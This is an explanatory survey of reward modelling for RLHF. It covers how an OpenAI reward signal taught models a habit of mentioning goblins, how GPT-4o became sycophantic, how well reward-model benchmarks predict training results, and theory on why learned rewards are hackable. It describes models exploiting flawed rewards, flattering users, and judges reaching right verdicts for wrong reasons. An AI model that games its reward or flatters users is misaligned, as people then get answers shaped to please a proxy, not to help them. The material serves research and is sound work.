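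OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to check how the reward signals scored answers generated during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy signal stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that fantasy prompts lead to both goblins and high scores. It doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Scoring the same answer with and without the word could separate the two effects, but the account doesn't mention such a test.

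OpenAI also doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. Tossing a coin 21 times gives 16 or more heads only about 1.3% of the time, so the pattern is probably not chance, provided the datasets were reasonably independent. The score difference may have been small, because with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, a difference of 0.2 is enough to multiply the odds of a goblin answer under the optimal policy by about seven.

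The account refers throughout to a "reward signal" without specifying whether it came from a model trained on preferences. It could equally have come from a language model grading answers against a written description of the personality. The case is good evidence about learned or automated rewards in general, but it isn't a known failure of a preference-based reward model.

### How the habit spread and outlived its reward

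OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of goblins and gremlins grew during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

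Developers can then spread the habit further through supervised fine-tuning, in which they often train models to imitate good answers from earlier models. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, and the policy starts to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers then become fine-tuning examples, which make the model still more likely to mention goblins. Removing the reward is then no longer enough, because the model also learns the habit from the examples. If developers also use such answers in preference pairs, the next reward model may learn to favour goblins.

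A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This fits the loop well. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects.

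An outside experiment suggests why reuse could matter so much. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to imitate answers that mentioned goblins. They trained them with no system prompt, with one of three other system prompts, or first without a prompt and then with one. The table shows how often the resulting models mentioned goblins.

| Training | Under the chosen system prompt | Under other prompts |
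|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Chosen system prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then chosen prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When a model was taught to mention goblins only under a particular prompt, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt. But once a model had learned the habit without a prompt, further training under a particular prompt also made goblins more common outside it. Goblins in OpenAI's general fine-tuning data might have prepared later models in a similar way. This evidence is only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation rather than through a reward, and their models were far smaller than OpenAI's.

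Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to keep goblin mentions from spreading to other prompts. While training a model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they added a KL penalty that kept its answers close to the original model's when there was no system prompt. In one model, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. Developers who want to keep a personality optional could try the same penalty.

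OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. For GPT-5.5, it relied on an instruction in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

### What the two accounts have in common

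In both cases, the usual measurements gave no clear warning and people noticed the problem first. Testers thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong, and a researcher happened to have seen a few mentions of goblins in a model's responses. OpenAI initially gave both observations too little weight. Neither behaviour had its own test beforehand, but both can now be added to a regression test suite.

Both accounts also support recording each reward signal separately. A total reward wouldn't have shown that ratings were gaining influence over the main signal, or that only the Nerdy signal stood out for favouring goblins. In both cases, OpenAI used a prompt instruction as a quick fix while it worked on the model or its training.

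Other lessons are each supported by only one case. The GPT-4o account is evidence that changes can be harmful in combination, and the goblin account is evidence that habits can spread through reused answers.

OpenAI has since looked for ways to find problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes language models that search real conversations for signs that a user is becoming unhappy, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. The method found repetitive habits, such as ending many messages with the same offer. It seems less suited to finding sycophancy, because flattery often pleases the user, or the goblin habit, because a single mention of a goblin wouldn't upset many people.

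### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can see the symptoms of a faulty reward, as when Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, plotted the rise in creature words from its own traffic. But the symptoms can be hard to reproduce and even harder to explain. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of asking GPT models short questions, such as naming a creature that starts with G, which GPT-5.5 answered with "giraffe" ten times out of ten. It concluded that the evidence pointed away from RLHF, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation, which traced the habit to a reward. Short direct questions were probably a poor test for a habit that appeared mainly in metaphors.

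Outsiders can check almost nothing about the causes, because OpenAI has not released the reward signals, their weights, the training answers or the full A/B results. They can't run a paired-edit test on the Nerdy reward, or retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs ratings to see whether the flattery disappears. OpenAI doesn't report having done that retraining either, so its explanation of the sycophancy remains a plausible diagnosis from people who could see the training.

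Another obstacle is that user conversations are private. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI now uses recent ChatGPT traffic to estimate how often the model will misbehave, tracking 20 categories of behaviour. Outsiders could try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but OpenAI cautions that older public chats may not reveal the same failures, or may reveal them at different rates.

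## Does a high benchmark score mean a good training signal?

Developers often choose a reward model by its public benchmark score because training a policy against every candidate would cost too much. These scores are good for ruling out poor reward models, but much less useful for predicting which of several good ones will train the best policy.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers already labeled better or worse. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the better answer higher. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first that developers used widely. It had 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt had one better and one worse answer, so random guessing would score 50%. The best reward models eventually reached about 95%, which left little room to tell them apart.

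*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers also checked that no prompt appeared in any of 20 common language model tests, since a reward model might otherwise do well by having seen the questions. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one above all three, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

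The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The sixth part, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and its scores differ less among the right answers than between right and wrong ones.

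Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the good answer above three bad ones. If a model ranks it above each bad answer 93% of the time and its errors are independent, it ranks it above all three 80% of the time. The top score rose from 77.2% in the paper's first version, achieved by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, to 84.1% in the latest version. In the first version, judging whether answers followed exact instructions was the hardest part, and no leading model scored above 55.3% on it.

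Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

### Good for picking answers, weaker for training

Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predicted their best-of-N results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models. To measure the best-of-N results, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills, then recorded the quality of the answer each reward model scored highest.

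The RewardBench 2 paper also used each of 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained on the same preference data with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models that suited the policy brought it to about the DPO level whether they had scored 49.8% or 68.5% on RewardBench 2. A low benchmark score usefully predicted poor training results, but above a modest level, higher scores came with little further improvement in the policy.

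Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These reward models were built on Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1, while the policy was Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from the same base model. They differed only in later training, a much smaller mismatch than one between model families. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Weakening the KL penalty didn't help.

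Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the trained model. This is sensible for PPO, though the evidence comes from only one policy. Amazon improved Rufus-Air with a downloaded reward model built on a different base model, so a mismatch in base models doesn't always prevent improvement.

### What people thought of the trained policies

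The nine tests in the PPO experiment measure skills, but people may care about other things. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, therefore asked people to judge the policies. They used each of nine reward models that did well on RewardBench to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers, and the team paired the top answer with a lower-ranked one as training data. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the trained models.

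The team compared these votes with many possible measures of a reward model and released the measures as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The table shows two of these measures for hard prompts, taken from *Preference Proxy Evaluations* by Frick, Li and colleagues, alongside the Arena scores of the trained policies. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs for which the reward model preferred the same answer as the human. Rank correlation shows how well the reward model ordered 20 chatbots from best to worst.

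| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
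| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means people would prefer its answers over the worst one's about 56% of the time. Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the chatbots better than any other reward model in the table, but it was the least accurate on individual answers and its policy was among the weakest. Training depends on choices between individual answers to the same prompt, so it makes sense that a reward model can rank whole chatbots well and still produce a weak policy.

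Accuracy on human choices best predicted the policies' results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest types of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but this is hard to interpret because all nine models had been chosen partly for high scores.

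With only nine reward models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also picked the best predictor after trying many. In the table above, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which several members of the team had helped to build. The experiment is good evidence that ranking chatbots is the wrong test for a training signal, but weaker evidence that accuracy on human choices is the right one.

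### Accuracy and regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used simulation to get more cases. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared a policy trained against the proxy with one trained against the gold model.

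The difference between the two is an estimate of regret, the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best available one. The researchers expressed it as a ratio:

share of possible gain achieved = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Here J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained against the proxy, and π* is the policy trained against the gold model. If training against the proxy raises the gold reward by 3 points and training against the gold model raises it by 4, the policy has achieved 75% of the possible gain.

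More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy therefore explained only about 41% of the variation in PPO results, and proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. The most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. Its policy's mean reciprocal rank was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always came first would score 1, and one that always came second would score 0.5.

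Wen and colleagues then looked for better ways to measure accuracy. Testing on answers from the policy's starting model didn't consistently help. The quality of the answers mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared excellent answers with average ones, perhaps because PPO soon moves the policy towards excellent answers. For best-of-N, comparing average answers with poor ones worked better. Using more answers per prompt also improved the predictions, even with the same labelling budget.

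*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that lists with one winner and several losers predicted best-of-N results better than pairs. Lists can also expose weaknesses that pairs miss. On questions about harmful requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the better of two answers 66% of the time but placed the winner above every loser in a list only 30% of the time.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

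*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, released in October 2026, describes a case in which accuracy usually pointed to the wrong choice. It compares two kinds of generative reward model for short stories. Answer-only judges name the better story straight away, while thinking judges write out their reasoning first. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge matched 79% of the votes on other pairs.
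2. The gold judge labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to imitate the verdicts. Thinking judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.
3. Each judge then trained a policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and a DPO update favoured the winner. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers dropped the pair.
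4. Every ten training steps, for about 460 steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories. The gold judge compared stories from different policies and stages, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned its choices into Elo ratings.

Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on the fixed story pairs at every size, but training with answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In the table, a positive gap favours the answer-only judge.

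| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo (95% interval) | Gap in average of five best ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 |

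The average peak gap of 126 points means the gold judge would prefer a story from the answer-only judge's policy about 67% of the time. Policies trained with thinking judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges.

A judge's ratings of the policy it is used to train can become misleading. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's rating of its policy rose from 1808 to 1971 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By then, a policy trained with an untrained thinking judge of the same size had a higher gold rating, 542.

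In another test, the researchers trained policies with successive versions of the same thinking judge. The version saved after 250 training steps was less accurate than the one saved after 300 (79.2% versus 82.3%), but it produced a better policy.

For a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the answer-only judge from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters also raised the best peak rating from 1488 to 1719. It can therefore be worth using a judge larger than the policy it trains.

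### How far to trust the gold judge

This experiment's main weakness is that the final ranking comes from one learned judge. The gold judge is answer-only, belongs to the same Qwen3 family as every other model in the study, and learned from votes on human-written stories. It and the other answer-only judges may share preferences that have little to do with good writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* acknowledges this possibility but doesn't rule it out.

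In a small check, a different, larger Qwen3 judge preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%). That result is compatible with no difference. No human raters compared the stories.

Repetition in the stories is another reason for doubt. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. As with Baldo and colleagues' "galactic" stories, a judge that sees only one or two stories at a time can't detect the repetition.

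The two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning itself caused the reversal. The intervals in the table cover uncertainty in the gold judge's comparisons but not variation between training runs. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set can poorly predict how a policy trained against that judge will score elsewhere, but weak evidence that people would prefer the answer-only policies.

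### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Two equally accurate reward models can lead to opposite results. Suppose a policy can give five answers to a prompt, each equally likely at first. Their true quality scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the policy's average quality is 2. The two reward models score the answers as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
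|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Good | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fair | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Poor | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Terrible | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The five answers make ten pairs, and each reward model orders six of them correctly, an accuracy of 60%. Model A ranks the terrible answer first but orders the other four correctly. Model B ranks the excellent answer first and makes its four mistakes among the rest.

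With a KL penalty coefficient β of 1, the best policy has an average quality of 1.27 under model A and 2.90 under model B. With β = 0.25, which lets the policy move further, the averages are 0.07 and 3.94. Stronger optimisation makes errors at the top of the ranking matter more and errors further down matter less, but a benchmark that samples pairs evenly gives all errors the same weight.

### A perfect ranking can still teach slowly

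Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies the variance of the reward across a policy's answers to a prompt. If the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same score, they provide little training signal.

In a simple policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and without a KL penalty, training changes that number at the rate

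π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) its reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely. If they score 0.9 and 0.1, the better answer's number rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.005, which is 40 times slower. Both reward models rank the pair perfectly.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to increase the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model will train the policy more slowly than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The second result assumes the simple kind of policy above, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters fit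 the general pattern. In some experiments, a proxy with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did.

Multiplying every score by ten doesn't fix low variance, because developers usually rescale rewards to a common range before comparing them. The reward model has to separate the answers that the policy actually produces. One that separates terrible answers from decent ones may work very well for training a weak policy but be useless for a policy that already produces only decent answers. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, and no single leaderboard can identify it. High variance isn't enough on its own, since a reward model that scores bad answers well above good ones will only make the policy worse faster.

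### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of analysis to sort errors by their effect on training. Overrating a bad answer is harmful, as with model A. But an error usually does no harm if the answer still scores below the policy's current average, because training still makes that answer less likely.

Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also harmless, but only if training doesn't last too long. The longer it lasts, the rarer the answers must be for the proof to hold. These errors can still do harm in best-of-N sampling with a large N.

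An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer one time in 1,000 and a mediocre one 10% of the time, with true rewards of 1 and 0.8. All its other answers have a reward of −1, so the average is about −0.82. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's number rises about 89 times as fast as the excellent one's. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and can keep doing so for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training raises the probability of the excellent answer directly.

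Shang and colleagues turned this into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse answer in the comparison still scores below the policy's average reward. They tested it by training four small policies (1 to 3 billion parameters) against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is better seen as support for the theory than as a dependable test.

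### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also score well on a fixed test set by relying on clues that happen to work there. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a generative judge's reasons with people's. They took written explanations from HelpSteer3's annotators and had a language model break each one into separate points. The judge lists its own reasons, and another language model matches them one to one with the human points. Their metric, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match.

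In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human annotators preferred the second answer and gave four reasons, including that the first answer never named the product and was too long. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer too, but o3's reasons matched three of the annotators' four, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini favored the second answer for its emojis and for a heading that described the text as under 100 characters, without checking the length.

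Rationale consistency measures how well a model's reasons for a verdict match human reasons. The best of 19 language models scored only about 40%. Training a judge only to reach the right verdict lowered its consistency from 25% to 21%, and raised the share of its reasons that merely praised one answer, without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. Also rewarding the judge for matching human reasons raised its consistency to 37%.

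Both trained judges were then used in RLHF. On Arena-Hard v2's creative-writing prompts, the policy trained by the judge with better reasons scored 69.1%, and the other policy scored 62.0%. On hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

The thinking judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also learned only from their verdicts, so they may have picked up reasoning that worked on human-written stories but failed on stories written by a policy. The paper raises this possibility but doesn't test it.

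The results don't show that rationale consistency predicts training outcomes better than accuracy does. The judge with better reasons was also more accurate, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench compared with 75.7%, so either advantage could explain why the policy trained with it was better.

### Which tests predict training best, and what they cost

The correlations in this table come from different models and measures of success, so they are only a rough guide to which test is better.

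| Test | How well it predicted results | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 for best-of-16, but little help in choosing among good models for PPO | Scoring answers to 1,865 prompts |
| Accuracy on human choices, weakest types of prompt | 0.80 for nine DPO policies judged by people | Thousands of human choices, which developers can reuse |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Usually better than ordinary accuracy, but below 0.4 | Sampling and scoring the policy's answers |
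| Rationale consistency | Not tested separately from accuracy | Written human reasons for each comparison |
| Trial training run | Measures the result directly | A training run and new human votes for each candidate |

RewardBench 2 seems good enough for choosing a reward model for best-of-N, at least on tasks like those in the study. For policy training, a developer can use it to discard weak candidates, then test the rest on human choices between answers to the prompts it plans to train on. That test should be more informative if each prompt has several answers, including some excellent ones. The developer can also check the spread of scores on the policy's own answers, which requires no human labels.

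A trial run is still the best test, because the result depends on the policy and the training method as well as the reward model. With 2,000 human votes, a developer can measure one policy's win rate against another to within about 2.2 percentage points. At $1.30 each, the votes cost about $2,600, plus the cost of computing. Full training runs can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Frick and colleagues, so trying out two or three finalists first is fairly cheap by comparison.

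Trial runs can mislead if they are too short or use too small a policy. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 320, while an 8-billion-parameter one peaked at about step 130. A 100-step trial would have missed the decline in both. Developers should run the trial with the policy they plan to train, for as long as they expect the real run to last, and have people compare answers from several points in the trial.

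## Can preference data show that the learned reward is the intended one?

Even unlimited preference data can't fully determine a reward function, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. This does no harm if they all lead to the same trained policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a precise test, under which a kind of data is good enough for a purpose if every reward function that fits it gives the same result for that purpose. Applying the test to RLHF means finding which reward functions fit the same comparisons and which of their differences change the policy.

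### A difference that does no harm

Comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined, because adding the same number c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x doesn't change the reward differences in the Bradley-Terry formula. It doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β either, because it multiplies both each answer's weight, π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and the normalizing constant Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels.

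If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known amount of noise, see everything that matters and compare every possible answer often enough, their choices reveal the exact difference in reward between any two answers to a prompt. Under these ideal conditions, the only remaining ambiguity is that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave the choices unchanged.

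The free constant for each prompt is harmless because a policy normally can't influence its prompts. In a long conversation it partly can, since its replies affect what the user writes next. If labellers compare only the next reply in the same conversation, they leave a free constant for every point the conversation could reach. A policy trained to maximise total reward could then steer towards points with high constants, whether or not people like where the conversation goes. Comparing whole conversations that start the same way would avoid this.

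### Gaps that change the policy

Preference data covers only the answers that were compared, so the reward model's scores for other answers depend on how it generalises. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the weights that affect reward differences. If, in each pair, both answers cite sources or neither does, any weight on citing sources fits the data equally well. The reward model will still score sourced and unsourced answers differently, but the difference will come from its base model and training settings.

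DPO can fail more directly, by putting probability on answers that are absent from its training data. Suppose the reference policy gives only answers A and B, half the time each, and the best policy would give A 73% of the time and B 27%. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two, so a policy that gives A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and some unseen third answer 90% has the same loss. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this can happen even when DPO's implicit reward is nearly right on the answers in the training data. Ordinary RLHF avoids this failure because it penalises KL divergence measured on the policy's own answers, and the divergence is infinite if the policy gives an answer that the reference policy never would. When they added such a penalty to DPO for a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model, the divergence fell from 69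 to 49 nats and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

A wrong model of how people choose can distort the learned reward even when the data cover every answer. Suppose the true reward of an excellent answer is 4 points higher than that of an ordinary one, but 10% of labels are coin flips. People then choose the excellent answer 93.4% of the time instead of 98.2%, and a Bradley-Terry model that ignores the coin flips infers a difference of only 2.65 points. If the reference policy gives the excellent answer a thousand times less often than the ordinary one, the best policy with β = 0.5 would give it 75% of the time under the true reward but 17% under the learned one. A wrong model of choice can also change which action appears best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs two small decision problems whose rewards produce identical preferences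 under a common model of choice, although the best first move is to the right in one and downwards in the other.

People's choices may also contain an unknown amount of noise. If the chance of preferring A is σ(k × true gap), comparisons reveal only k times the gap, so a gap of 1 with k = 4 looks the same as a gap of 4 with k = 1. A developer can compensate for one overall k by adjusting β. But if labellers judge code carefully and medical advice carelessly, k differs between the two, and a single β lets the policy drift much further on code. Within one prompt, the reward model may also give too much weight to qualities that people judge consistently, such as formatting, and too little to qualities they find hard to judge, such as accuracy.

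Perfectly consistent labellers don't solve this problem, because their choices show only which of two options has the higher reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that if labellers' mistakes follow the assumed formula, the gap between the two rewards can be inferred from how often they make mistakes, since people make more of them when the gap is small.

Stronger assumptions can fill some of these gaps. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) considers data from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, such as how long the preferred answers tend to be. If the reward depends on the relevant features in the same way in every environment, and some further conditions hold, the relevant features are identifiable up to a reversible transformation. But a developer needs evidence beyond the labels to know which features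 are spurious.

### How a tiny average error can cause a large loss

Suppose the reference policy gives one bad answer with probability 0.0001. That answer has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of 10. For every other answer, both rewards are 0. The average error under the reference policy is 0.0001 × 11, or 0.0011.

With β = 1, the best policy for the learned reward gives the bad answer a weight of 0.0001 × e¹⁰, or about 2.2, and the other answers a combined weight of about 1. The policy therefore gives the bad answer about 69% of the time, and its average true reward falls from almost 0 to −0.69. It would give the bad answer only 1.5% of the time with β = 2, and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.5.

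An ordinary test would probably miss the error. Only about one pair in 5,000 sampled from the reference policy contains the bad answer, so a test of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of including no such pair. Even with unlimited test data, the average Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.694 instead of 0.693.

Song, Swamy and colleagues prove a limit on how much damage an average error can do. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that rewards are bounded. Up to a constant factor,

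regret ≤ C · √(average squared error)

Here the squared error is averaged over the reference policy's answers, and regret includes the KL penalty. C is the largest factor by which any policy within a certain KL limit makes an answer more likely than under the reference policy. In the example, the square root is 0.11. A policy that always gave the bad answer would be 9.2 nats from the reference policy, well within the theorem's 20-nat limit, so C is at least 10,000. The bound on regret is therefore at least 1,100 points, which is correct but too loose to be useful, since the actual regret is about 6.4, mostly from the penalty.

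A KL limit doesn't necessarily keep C small. A policy can stay within 5 nats of the reference policy and still give one answer half the time, even if that is tens of thousands of times as often as the reference policy gives it. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found quite different regret for reward models of similar accuracy.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when optimising a proxy reward is safe regardless of the path training takes. It defines a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

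A proxy reward can rank every answer correctly and still favor a worse policy. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and proxy rewards of 10, 4 and 0. A policy that always gives B has a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 4. If training changes it to give A half the time and C half the time, its average proxy reward rises to 5, but its average true reward falls to 5.

The paper proves that when every policy is allowed, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For a single prompt, the proxy must then equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The condition is this strict because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of its answers, and a policy can mix answers in any proportion. If the proxy gets the relative size of any gaps between rewards wrong,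 it ranks some mixture incorrectly against another policy. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't remove the problem, because both groups still contain policies that mix in small amounts of other answers.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily cause harm. In the example, training until the proxy reward is as high as possible always ends with A, which is also the best result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, partly because it counts mistakes that are unlikely to come up in training. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment.

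### What restores useful guarantees

One option is to consider only a finite set of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, if the policies don't all behave identically, some unhackable proxy exists that isn't constant and doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. In their example, a robot may clean any combination of three rooms, worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that values each room at 1 is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the third alone. A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a policy also has a finite set, but the theorem doesn't show that the developer's reward model is unhackable.

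Another option is to limit optimisation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's answers. They count it as hackable if optimising it fully can make the policy worse than the reference policy. If the correlation is ρ, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

where each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the trained policy's answers, minus 1.

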